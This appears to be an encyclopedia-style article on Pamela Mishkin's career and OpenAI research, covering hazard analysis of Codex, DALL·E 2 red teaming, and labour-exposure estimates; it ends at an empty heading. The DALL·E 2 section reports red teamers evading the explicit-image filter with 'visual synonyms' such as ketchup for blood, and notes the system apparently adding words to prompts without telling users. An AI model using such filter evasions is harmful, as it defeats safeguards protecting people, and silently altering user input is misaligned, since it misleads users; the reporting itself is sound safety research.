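# Pamela Mishkin: career and research on the risks and economic effects of AI models

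## Education, early jobs and the move to OpenAI

Pamela Mishkin is a computer scientist and technology policy researcher who worked in economic policy, government and human-rights technology before joining OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She is known mostly for papers she wrote with colleagues there, including an analysis of the hazards of a model that writes computer code and an estimate of how much of people's work language models could affect.

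A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose, answer questions and write code. In *Nothing Breaks Like A.I. Heart* (The Pudding, 2021), Mishkin gives the example of the prompt "Hello my name", which a model will usually continue with "is". The model then predicts the next word from the extended prompt, and repeating this process produces a paragraph. GPT-3, the model Mishkin was writing about, had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. She compares a parameter very roughly to a synapse; the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses.

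In 2020, OpenAI was a San Francisco company whose stated mission was to build general-purpose AI that is safe, reliable and benefits all humanity. It introduced GPT-3 that May and soon afterwards launched its first commercial product, an interface (API) through which customers' software could send prompts to its models and get text back (OpenAI, 2020).

### Education and policy work

Most of the public information about Mishkin's life before OpenAI comes from one undated personal web page. It lists a BA in computer science and mathematics from Williams College, a liberal arts college in Massachusetts, and an MPhil, a master's degree, in technology policy from the University of Cambridge, where Mishkin was a Herchel Smith Fellow. Herchel Smith set up the fellowship in 1979 so that Williams graduates could spend two years at Emmanuel College, Cambridge, according to Williams College's *Members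 of the Class of 2011 Receive Fellowships for Graduate Study*. Mishkin does not name a Cambridge college or give years for either degree.

According to the same page, Mishkin researched economic policy at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the regional banks of the US central banking system, and worked with the British government's digital, culture, media and sport department on online advertising policy. It is unclear from the page whether the department employed her or which role came first. She later led product management at The Whistle, a small start-up making tools for international human rights groups.

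The remaining jobs, listed under "Other hats", are software work at Lumi Labs and Google, research at the MIT Center for Civic Media and at Harvard's Berkman Center, which studies the internet and society, and data work at Beacon Research and Digital Divide Data. The list gives no titles or dates, so any of these could have been a summer internship or a full-time post, and could have come before, between or after her degrees. In 2021 Mishkin called herself a machine learning engineer, though much of the list concerns public institutions and the civic uses of technology.

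### The Whistle and the verification problem

The Whistle left a fuller public record than most start-ups of its size because it was also an academic project. The sociologist Ella McPherson founded it at Cambridge. She and Scott Limbrick worked on the prototype with money from a British research council fund, according to the Centre of Governance and Human Rights' *The Whistle*. Elsewhere, the Centre dates this grant to 2015 and records a later, larger one from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme.

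Bystanders can film abuse on their smartphones and post it, often from places that outside investigators cannot reach. The project began because human rights organisations cannot use this footage until they know it is real. The University of Cambridge's *'Syrian Hero Boy'* is named after the standard cautionary example, a video that appeared on YouTube in November 2014 in which a boy seemed to run through gunfire to rescue a younger girl. Millions of people watched it, but the Norwegian film-maker Lars Klevberg had shot it in Malta, on the set of *Gladiator*. McPherson argued that an organisation caught relying on such material, in a campaign or in court, can lose its credibility at once. The Whistle told RightsCon, an annual conference on technology and human rights, that people recycle footage of real events out of context far more often than they stage it.

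Verification means checking a report against other sources. An investigator can compare the landmarks in a video with maps, compare the sky with weather records, search for earlier copies of an image, or look into the online history of whoever posted it. Tools for all of this existed by the time of the talk, but investigators were using less witness material than might be expected. The team gave several reasons. Witnesses often did not know what metadata was (the details of who, what, where and when that make a report checkable) or that they should include it. Many investigators had not learned the new tools, which were changing quickly. Those who had learned them had to open each one separately and retype the same details, and the results might be inconclusive.

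The team's larger worry was that if checking is slow and investigators are short of time, the reports that get through will tend to come from people who are easy to check. These people have a visible online history and some idea of what evidence should look like. Witnesses with few resources, who may need help the most, drop out. This is a problem of fairness as well as accuracy, because an investigator who applies the same standard of proof to every video will still hear more from some groups than from others.

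The Whistle used a phone and web form to prompt witnesses for missing details as they uploaded their reports, when they could still turn on location services or pan across the horizon. The form also explained why the details mattered. A dashboard gathered the reports for the organisation and put the checking tools on one screen. In the design the team presented at RightsCon, the dashboard would also run some checks automatically, such as opening Google Street View at the reported location.

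Nobody has published the dates that would show how much of this existed when Mishkin worked there. CORDIS's *Making Supplier Networks Transparent, Understandable and Responsive*, a progress report on the EU-funded project that included The Whistle, covers the eighteen months to December 2018. By then the team had a working reporting form and dashboard, had revised both in response to user comments, and had helped to launch two campaigns, Rape is a Crime and End Everyday Racism. The listed results do not include automated cross-checking. The working product seems to have been a careful system for collecting and handling reports, with less automatic verification than in the early descriptions.

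The Whistle also stayed small on purpose. McPherson wanted local organisations to hold the data and judge the dangers in their own setting, because a single global store of testimony would have put witnesses at risk. Computer Weekly describes a "slow-tech" start-up that rejected Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things, and went through many rounds of design with the people who would use its tools. The Whistle's *Wherever they are, with whatever technology they have at hand* names four partners, including Global Rights Nigeria and Humans for Rights Network, and describes cases ranging from workplace abuse to conditions in refugee camps.

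The evidence for Mishkin's role in The Whistle comes from her own page. She is not among the eight people listed in the University of Cambridge's article on the project, or on The Whistle's later team page, which names someone else as product lead. The team page must date from after June 2019, because it mentions a member's graduation that month. Neither list contradicts her account, since a university project with changing staff could easily have had another product manager in between. But because neither list includes her, no particular feature of The Whistle can safely be attributed to her.

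### Dating the arrival at OpenAI

Mishkin's page doesn't give a start date for OpenAI either, so the date has to come from other documents. The earliest is OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the 5 January announcement of a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that produced images from written captions. It lists Mishkin among seven "supporting authors". OpenAI also said there that it planned to study how such models would affect certain kinds of work and professions, and how biased their output might be. Mishkin's later papers took up both subjects, though nothing in the announcement connects her with that passage.

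In February, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) published *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which presented CLIP, a system that learned about images by matching pictures to their captions, using 400 million pairs from the internet. Mishkin is ninth of the twelve authors, all of whom give OpenAI as their affiliation. Mishkin's essay for The Pudding, an online magazine of visual and interactive journalism, appeared in March, no later than the 9th, when FlowingData's *A.I. love story* (2021) pointed readers to it. In the essay, Mishkin calls OpenAI "my employer".

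The essay gives one earlier date, late July 2020, when Mishkin writes that she got access to GPT-3. She could have used the model without working at OpenAI, which had opened its API by then. She also mentions leaving England for a new job in San Francisco, but gives neither the employer nor the year. The documents indicate that Mishkin was contributing to OpenAI's work by the first days of January 2021, and she may well have joined some months before.

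### An essay written with GPT-3

*Nothing Breaks Like A.I. Heart* is a personal essay that also explains language models to people who had never used one, which was nearly everyone in March 2021. Mishkin wrote part of it and GPT-3 generated part of it. Readers can click marked phrases to swap in other wording from the model, and at several points they choose how the story continues. FlowingData compared it to a cross between a choose-your-own-adventure book and Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks in a story.

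In a methodology note at the end, Mishkin and her collaborators say they generated the text with either the basic 175-billion-parameter model or a version with extra training in following instructions. For the longer passages, they pasted in a few paragraphs of the essay and let the model continue. For the short phrases, they used few-shot prompting, which means including a few examples of the desired output in the prompt. They wrote a heading, such as "Lists of classic Cambridge activities", followed by some samples that fitted the sentence, and the model supplied more of the same kind. Few-shot prompting doesn't retrain the model, so the examples affect its output only while they are in the prompt.

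Mishkin says she wanted a reference to Estelle's song "American Boy" in one place but could not get the model to produce it. Other references came too easily. With *You've Got Mail* in the prompt, the model would return *Sleepless in Seattle*, which felt to her like cheating.

They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. The program divides each candidate word's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. As a result, the model almost always picks the most likely word when the temperature is low, and raising it gives less likely words a better chance. Most of the essay's generated text comes from settings between 0.7 and 0.9. For one section they lowered the temperature, and the model kept repeating the same few short sentences with small changes.

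Mishkin attributes such loops to "overfitting", in which a model in effect memorises its training text and predicts that all other text will resemble it. She uses the term loosely. Her own method suggests that the temperature setting is a more direct cause. The same model looped more readily at a lower temperature, so at least some of the repetition in that section must come from the setting. Her account of another limit is sounder. GPT-3 could handle only a certain number of words, including both prompt and reply, and it wrote to a requested length, so it might stop mid-sentence or continue past a good ending.

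The essay's discussion of harm is brief and blunt. GPT-3 learned from internet forums among other sources, and Mishkin writes that it "learns the toxicity of these forums". Biases encoded in a model do real damage once the model is in use. OpenAI had usage rules and offered a content filter, but she judged that there was "significant work to do". She refers readers to the original GPT-3 paper and, notably for an employee of a company selling a large language model, to a critical paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of such models. She states that she picked the generated passages by hand, partly to show particular tendencies of the model and partly to spare readers its worst output, so the essay doesn't show how often GPT-3 produced something offensive.

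The essay uses a false name for the other person in it. Mishkin chose the name after some research, so that it would be close enough to the real one for the model's responses to be a fair substitute. This choice also bears on bias, because the precaution makes sense only if a name alone can change what a model writes. Mishkin and others at OpenAI later tested that possibility in chatbots.

The author's note at the end has aged best. In it, Mishkin argues that the obvious rule for honest use of a language model, marking every passage it wrote, is insufficient because the model also affected her own writing. When its reply missed the point of a prompt, she cut detail and nuance from the prompt until the reply came out right. She then began to repeat herself, drift and settle for clichés that were close enough to the truth. "Over time and drafts, the inputs and outputs converge," she writes.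 She compares the process to working with an editor, though a less patient and compassionate one, and to posting on a technology platform and letting it affect how one sees oneself.

Mishkin's essay is one writer's account of one piece of writing, and nobody measured anything. It does describe an effect that a disclosure label would miss, since a writer could delete every generated sentence and still keep habits picked up while working with the model. In *Teaching AI Literacy with "Nothing Breaks Like A.I. Heart"*, Marc Watkins builds a class exercise around the essay in which students have to explain what it means for a story to take on the shape of the model. Watkins introduces GPT-3 as an earlier version of the technology behind ChatGPT, which did not exist when Mishkin wrote the essay.

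## Assessing the risks of OpenAI's models before release

Between 2021 and 2023, OpenAI's policy researchers tried to work out how the company's models could do harm before large numbers of people used them. They listed possible hazards, asked outsiders to look for flaws, and published accounts of problems they had not solved. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of the most advanced AI systems, according to *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile by the think tank CNAS. Gretchen Krueger worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the main risk documents of those years. The documents do not give Krueger's job title and are too old to show Krueger's current position.

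Mishkin worked on the same documents, as one of two primary authors of a 2022 paper on the hazards of code-writing models and the first of five authors of the risk document for DALL·E 2, an image generator. The credits on OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page list her in a group of 19 people, with Brundage and Krueger, under the heading "Comms, Policy, Legal, Ops, Safety, and Security". That heading is too broad to prove that she belonged to Brundage's team, and the papers are better evidence of what she worked on.

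### Why ordinary tests missed the harms of code-writing models

Codex was a GPT language model that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model and gave a first account of its risks. A year later, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin, Joshua Achiam, Krueger and Brundage, 2022) set out the method behind that account.

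Hazard analysis comes from safety engineering. Engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, then rate how severe and how likely each one is. To do this, they need some idea of what the system can do and how it fails, and in 2021 nobody understood either well for a model like Codex. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore tested Codex's abilities first and used the results to estimate how likely each hazard was.

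The existing measures of code were little help. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, because more branches give a programmer more chances to make a mistake. Algorithmic complexity describes how the running time grows as the input gets larger. Both describe the finished code and leave out how hard the request was. Most tests of code generators also asked for one small function at a time. They did not check whether the code might be unfair to anyone, so a program that sorts people into exactly two genders could pass if it ran correctly.

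Khlaaf and colleagues proposed grading the specification, meaning the description of what the program should do. A low-level specification might name one function and its inputs. A high-level one states an intention and leaves the design open, so the model has to work out all the smaller requirements before it can write anything. Requests also differ in the reasoning they demand, and here the paper borrows from formal specification, a family of mathematical notations that engineers use mainly for safety-critical systems:

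- **Variables.** The model has to keep track of several quantities that depend on one another.
- **Time.** Some requests include a safety property, such as never dividing by zero, or a liveness property, such as a loop that must eventually end.
- **Concurrency.** Parts of a program that run at once must not corrupt each other's data or block each other for ever.
- **Nondeterminism.** The same input may properly give different outputs, as in a random number generator.
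- **Hyperproperties.** These compare several runs of a program. In one example, users with low security clearance must see the same output whatever users with high clearance have entered.

Codex could relate two or three variables but struggled with four or more, even when the request was short. It handled simple safety and liveness conditions in narrow tasks, but all its attempts at code requiring fairness between processes or synchronisation were wrong. It could write enough routine machine-learning code that a user could correct the rest, but it could not design a system across several modules, let alone meet the requirements for an aircraft. Its success also depended on how familiar the task was. Codex often succeeded at a common exercise but failed at an unusual request of similar size, and changing one word in a request could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

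The paper describes these results in words and gives no pass rates. An expert had to read and classify the outputs, so another team would find it hard to repeat the exercise or measure progress from one model to the next. The findings are about a model from 2021 and do not show what later coding models can do.

### Taking one hazard through the framework

Once the team had a rough picture of Codex's abilities, they looked for hazards in six areas: applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They started from a US military standard for rating hazards but found the usual definitions of severity too narrow, so they added harms that a language model could cause through what it writes, such as inciting violence, discriminating against a group, or leading people into serious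 errors of judgement. Misinformation counted only if it led to harm, so a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating, for example, was excluded.

Each hazard gets a number for severity and a letter for likelihood. Catastrophic harm includes death. Critical harm includes serious errors affecting many people, major harm includes serious errors affecting a few, and minor harm leaves no lasting damage. The number and letter together lead to a decision:

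| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Review |
| Critical (2) | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review |
| Major (3) | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review | Review |
| Minor (4) | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

"Stop" means the company must halt operations and fix the problem at once. "Senior decision" means the risk is undesirable and upper management must accept or reject it. The company can accept a "review" risk once managers have reviewed it, and an "accept" risk without review.

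In one of the paper's examples of biased code, a programmer uses Codex to write software that classifies people by gender or another sensitive characteristic. Codex suggests code that allows only two genders, the programmer accepts it, and the finished application misgenders people. The harm could be worse if programmers take the suggestion to be standard practice. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B, critical and probable, which falls in a "stop" cell. They added that it mattered that the harm would fall mostly on particular groups.

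The team then proposed controls: rules on use and access, blocking some completions, documenting the model's limits and choosing training data more carefully. In one example of blocking from the paper, the system shouldn't expand "f" into "female" on its own, but could reasonably do so after "fem". With these controls, the risk rating drops to 2C. The severity is unchanged, but the likelihood falls from probable to occasional, and senior managers decide what to do instead of operations having to stop. Red teaming and continued evaluation would then test whether the controls worked.

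Changing the rating by one letter, from B to C, allows the company to sell a product it would otherwise have to stop, yet nobody had measured that change. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that they often lacked the data for numerical estimates, and that the effect of each control on the rating was still an open question. The team rated the use of Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because the model was too weak. After limits on the number of requests and on helper functions, the rating became 3E, which is less severe but equally improbable. Yet limiting requests would normally make such a project less likely, without making the resulting deaths less serious. The decision is the same under either rating, and the table is only a simplified sample, but the ratings clearly depended on the judgement of the people who assigned them. The paper recommends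 a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law.

The paper cited a principle from British safety law for choosing among controls, that the remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable once the costs are weighed against the benefits. To stop programmers "falling asleep at the wheel", an interface could highlight generated code or add a short delay before the next suggestion. The paper also recommended research on how code-writing models would affect jobs, a subject Mishkin took up in a 2023 paper on the labour market.

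### DALL·E 2: red teaming and a staged release

DALL·E 2 made and edited images from written descriptions. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the technical paper on the model, covers its risks in a few paragraphs and argues that they depend on the training data, the safeguards and who has access. It refers readers to a separate analysis of the actual product, "Risks and Limitations", which Mishkin wrote with Lama Ahmad, Brundage, Krueger and Girish Sastry. OpenAI published the analysis in April 2022, when the DALL·E 2 preview began. The file was named "system-card", the term OpenAI still uses for its published documents on a system's risks, tests, safeguards and known limits.

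In February, before the preview, OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers to red team the system, or deliberately try to make it produce harmful or faulty output, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). This was the first launch for which OpenAI used outside red teamers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which Mishkin wrote with three others, describes the earlier work on GPT-3 and Codex as preliminary.

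The red teamers found they could get around the ban on explicit images with "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like forbidden ones. In *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter summary of the risk document, Fawzi gives the example that the system refused to draw a man with blood all over his shirt but would draw a man covered in ketchup. OpenAI strengthened its defences against such prompts before deployment, though Fawzi still lists the problem among the known limits at launch.

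OpenAI followed one of the red team's main suggestions, to start with trusted users only. About 400 people had access at first, including employees, board members, academics and artists, and none could use the images commercially. In May, OpenAI began adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. By then users had made more than 3 million images, according to *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022). OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed that about 30% of the flagged images were violations. That is at most about 15 in 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The figure is encouraging, but it leaves out violations that nobody flagged, and OpenAI had told early users not to share realistic pictures of faces. The wider beta release followed in July.

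### Bias, and a filter that made it worse

The risk document openly described stereotypes in DALL·E 2's images. According to Fawzi's summary, DALL·E 2 showed mostly men when asked for a CEO and mostly women when asked for a nurse. It also overrepresented white people and showed Western weddings, restaurants and homes by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* adds that the system showed flight attendants as women and judges as men.

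Some of the bias came from a safety measure. OpenAI had removed violent and sexual images from the training data. To test whether this worked, it trained an earlier image model, GLIDE, on both the full and the filtered data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filtered version made fewer explicit images. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version tended to show men, and the filtered version showed men almost exclusively.

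OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that a filter for sexual content would therefore remove more pictures of women. The filter itself might also have been biased. Filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, which supported the idea that it was removing women disproportionately. OpenAI deliberately made the filter overcautious, since it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

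OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of image that the filter had thinned out. Suppose a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs from a dataset that had equal numbers of each. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one, and counting every dog picture twice in training restores the balance. To do this without choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to predict whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered data, using equal numbers from each. If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, that kind of image is four times as common there as in the filtered data (0.8 divided by 0.2), so it gets a weight of 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple, because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad groups it affected.

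After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. By that measure, reweighting removed most of the bias that the filter had added. It did not correct the bias in the original data, and the model trained on unfiltered data had also drawn too many male CEOs.

OpenAI later tried to deal with the remaining bias outside the model. When a prompt such as "firefighter" gave no race or gender, the system began producing a more varied group of people. OpenAI reported in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harm reports, records that researchers noticed the system apparently adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts without telling the user. Adding words would change the pictures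 without changing the model's own associations.

### The argument over releasing a biased model

Vox gave OpenAI credit for the smaller release but asked why it had released the model at all when it knew about the bias and couldn't fix it. Some experts wanted companies to wait for ethics research to catch up. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, said the field did not even have standard ways to measure bias. Mishkin and her co-authors had themselves warned that even a harmless preview could encourage competitors to invest in similar technology.

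Brundage told Vox that no company had a good answer to bias, and that much of the work for now was being open with users about the limits. He defended the preview, saying that researchers cannot predict everything and that "it's valuable to get in contact with reality". He also said some OpenAI researchers were keen to release the model because others were catching up.

His argument for contact with reality reasonably supports letting 400 people try a system. It is weaker support for the public release three months later, because OpenAI already knew about the stereotypes and didn't need thousands more users to find them. His remark about competitors is candid, but it suggests that safety wasn't the only influence on the timing. Still, OpenAI was more careful than it had been with GPT-3, which it gave to selected businesses for commercial use while outside scholars were still studying its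 bias.

### How the assessments had changed by 2026

By 2024, red teaming had become a routine part of launching OpenAI's most advanced models. Ahmad and colleagues write that the company chooses testers to suit the system. For GPT-4, a language model, it prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL·E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. Testers record their prompts, the outputs and a risk rating, which OpenAI can turn into automated tests for later versions.

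Testers who get an early version without safeguards can see what the model is capable of, but the finished product may behave differently. Waiting for the public version lets them test all the protections, but by then users already have access. Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing the version that suits the aim of each exercise. They also list independent assessment among the benefits of using outsiders, although OpenAI's own staff generally make the first decisions about what to test. The outside audits that Brundage now promotes would give the developer less control over those decisions.

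OpenAI's image safeguards have grown too. DALL·E 2 had filters for prompts and uploaded pictures, along with monitoring for misuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes similar checks on inputs, plus one that examines each finished image before the user sees it. That check could in principle catch the image of the man covered in ketchup, which a filter reading only the prompt would let through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes the same basic protections with some additions.

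### InstructGPT and the other model papers

Mishkin is also a listed author of papers that present models, including one of the most influential of the period. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT. A model trained only to predict text may continue a request instead of answering it, so OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on human judgements. People first wrote examples of good responses for the model to imitate. Others compared several of its outputs, and OpenAI then trained a second model to predict which they would prefer. Those predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns higher scores. Evaluators preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

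The bibliography page *Pamela Mishkin* lists eight papers from 2021 to 2023. Besides InstructGPT, the hazard analysis and two 2023 papers on other subjects, they include four about models:

- **CLIP (2021)**, the picture-and-caption system.
- **Codex (2021)**, the code-writing model.
- **GLIDE**, an image generator with 3.5 billion parameters and the forerunner of DALL·E 2.
- **Point-E (2022)**, which made three-dimensional shapes, in the form of clouds of points, from written prompts.

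The page lists the number of papers as "at least" eight, so Mishkin may have contributed to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 even though it isn't included.

These papers are weak evidence of what she did. The paper by Chen and colleagues has 58 authors, from engineers to company leaders such as Greg Brockman and Mira Murati, and Mishkin is seventeenth. She could have written part of the risk discussion, tested the model, or done something else. *GLIDE*, by Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, has only eight authors, with Mishkin fifth, but asterisks mark only the first three names. Even in the hazard paper, where a note lists her and Khlaaf as primary authors, it is unclear which of them devised the capability tests and which the risk ratings.

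## Measuring how much work language models could affect

OpenAI's work on Codex also raised the question of how code-writing models would affect workers and firms. In *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) set out a plan for studying this and invited outside researchers to help. Mishkin, who had researched economic policy at the New York Fed, co-led the work with Sam Manning of OpenResearch. OpenAI said it took this on because its own choices about designing and releasing AI systems could change their economic effects and who benefited.

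In March 2023, Mishkin, Manning and Tyna Eloundou, who had also co-written the agenda, widened the question from code to nearly all paid work in the United States, working with Daniel Rock, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) examined what share of each occupation's tasks a language model could speed up substantially. Eloundou and Mishkin worked at OpenAI, and Manning listed both OpenAI and OpenResearch as affiliations. The four contributed equally and were listed alphabetically, with Mishkin as the corresponding author.

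The title "GPTs are GPTs" is a pun. In the names of OpenAI's models, GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Economists use the same letters for a general-purpose technology, such as printing or the steam engine, which keeps improving, spreads through the whole economy and leads people to invent other things around it. Eloundou and colleagues took the improvement as established and looked for evidence of the spread and the related inventions. They counted tasks, which can show how far a technology could spread but not how far it has spread, so the word "are" in the title is slightly stronger than the method supports. The paper also ends with a play on the letters, a conclusion by GPT-4 that the team reworked until nearly every word began with G, P or T, in that order.

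### What counts as exposure

A task is exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it at equal quality. Quality is equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They wanted a threshold that raters could apply easily, and they set it high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates.

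The raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful model. They were to assume that the model could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year unless the user supplied it. They then chose a label:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model saves less than half the time or makes the result worse. Repairing factory equipment is E0 because it takes hands, and so is anything that needs a lot of human contact.
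- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, at least halves the time. Translation, editing and summarising a medium-length document are examples.
- **E2, exposure with added software.** The model alone is not enough, but it is easy to imagine a program built on it that would be. Searching a company's own records is E2. So is prescribing allergy medication, since the model could suggest a diagnosis and write up the notes but a doctor would still have to decide.

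Raters used a separate label for tasks that also needed image tools, which the analysis merged with E2.

Each occupation gets three scores based on the labels of its tasks. Alpha counts only the E1 tasks and is meant as a lower bound. Zeta counts E1 and E2 tasks equally and is meant as an upper bound. Beta gives each E2 task half the weight of an E1 task, because somebody still has to pay for the extra software and build it. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, its alpha is 2/10, or 0.2. Its beta is (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.4, and its zeta is (2 + 4)/10, or 0.6.

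| Measure | Formula | Ten-task example | Average task score, human raters | Average task score, GPT-4 | US workers with about half their tasks or more exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Beta | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 19% |
| Zeta | E1 + E2 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 49% |

The choice of measure greatly affects the result. In the example, software could eventually speed up six of the ten tasks, but the occupation scores below 50% on beta, the measure used for the paper's best-known figures.

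### How people and GPT-4 rated the tasks

The tasks came from O\*NET, a database of American occupations that lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. It also lists 2,087 broader work activities that occupations can share. The authors labelled the activities that clearly required physical work. For the other activities and some of the tasks, they used labels from contractors who had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, the kind of work used to develop InstructGPT. GPT-4 labelled every task, paired with its occupation.

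People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of labels under alpha and 82.1% under zeta, but the alpha figure is much closer to what chance would produce. Both raters marked only about 15% of tasks as E1, so assigning that label at random at the same rate would still give about 75% agreement, compared with about 50% under zeta. The correlation between their labels was 0.22 for alpha and 0.65 for zeta. They broadly agreed on which tasks a model could speed up with help from other software, but agreed much less about what it could do alone. The published averages imply that GPT-4 gave the E1 label to only about a third of the tasks that people had labelled E1.

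Even the better figure calls for some caution, because the authors had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels.

### The headline numbers

About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least 50% exposed. Both figures use beta. The 10% threshold is low, since an occupation with ten equal tasks reaches it with one E1 task or two E2 tasks. A model alone could substantially speed up about 15% of all tasks, and adding software that did not exist yet raised that share to between 47% and 56%.

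Better-paid occupations tended to have higher scores, though there were many exceptions in both directions. O\*NET sorts occupations into five zones by how much preparation they need. In the lowest zone, which includes dishwashers, no workers were in occupations with a beta score above 50%. The share of workers in such occupations was 6% in the second zone, 11% in the third and 34.5% in the fourth, which includes graphic designers and database administrators. It fell to 26% in the highest zone, which includes lawyers and pharmacists. Earlier research had found that automation mainly threatened people doing routine work, but routine manual work had low scores here. Thirty-four occupations, among them stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks on any measure.

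*GPTs are GPTs* appeared in the journal *Science* in 2024 with different headline numbers. The abstract leaves out the 80% and 19% figures. It instead estimates that about 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by models with simple interfaces, and just over 46% could when current and likely future software is included. The closest figures in the preprint, the version released before journal publication, were slightly higher, at 3% and 49% of workers.

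### Why exposure is not a forecast of job loss

If a model halves the time a translator needs for each document, clients may hire fewer translators, or lower prices may bring in enough new work to keep them all busy. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure to cover both cases, and they did not predict when firms would adopt the technology. Lawyers, for instance, save little time if they have to check every document a model cites.

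The authors also acknowledged that treating a job as a list of tasks may leave out skills that nobody writes down, or miss that one task cannot start until another is done. If the list does not represent how people work, they wrote, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Even with a good list, the weights given to tasks can mislead. Barbers, for example, came out with fairly high exposure because the scores did not reflect how important each task was to the job.

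The ratings depend on judgement. Slightly changing the instructions lowered GPT-4's average score across occupations from 0.33 to 0.26. On the zeta measure, people rated 15 occupations as fully exposed, while GPT-4 gave 86 that rating. Eloundou and colleagues published both sets of ratings and treated neither as the truth, which is reasonable, but anyone who uses the scores has to choose between them.

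The raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations and did not do the jobs they were rating. Mishkin and her co-authors accepted that this could bias their judgement of unfamiliar work. For most activities, the raters did not know which occupation was involved. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both an online merchant, who can do it all on a computer, and a casino cashier, who hands over cash. The team collected more labels where disagreement was large, and said that good ratings would need people who knew the occupations. Surveying workers could also introduce bias, since people may underrate a tool that threatens their income, but workers would have caught mistakes such as rating the cashier's task the same as the merchant's.

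OpenAI had an interest in the result, because an estimate that a product could affect most of the workforce is good advertising as well as a warning. Three of the four authors had OpenAI affiliations, the contractors had worked for the company, and the second rater was its own model. The paper states the affiliations and discloses that GPT-4 and ChatGPT helped with writing and coding, but its discussion of limitations doesn't mention a conflict of interest. It also compares the scores with earlier measures of exposure to AI, software and robots, which together with wages explained roughly 60% to 72% of the variation in the scores. That is some reassurance that the scores don't simply reflect a company's view of its own product, though it can't show that they are set at the right level.

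A research review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that measures of exposure and of actual use often rank occupations differently. For example, several clerical occupations score high on exposure, but their workers make little use of AI. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) tried to reconcile the two kinds of measure in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Their measure, "observed exposure", combines what models could do in theory with data on what people use them for. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics brought exposure into official statistics with its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). Equitable Growth, another think tank, warns that any study based on exposure scores is only as reliable as the method used to produce them.

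Some of the 2023 labels are also out of date. Raters put summarising long documents and looking up current facts under E2 because both then needed extra software, but ordinary chatbots can now do both.

### What happened to young workers

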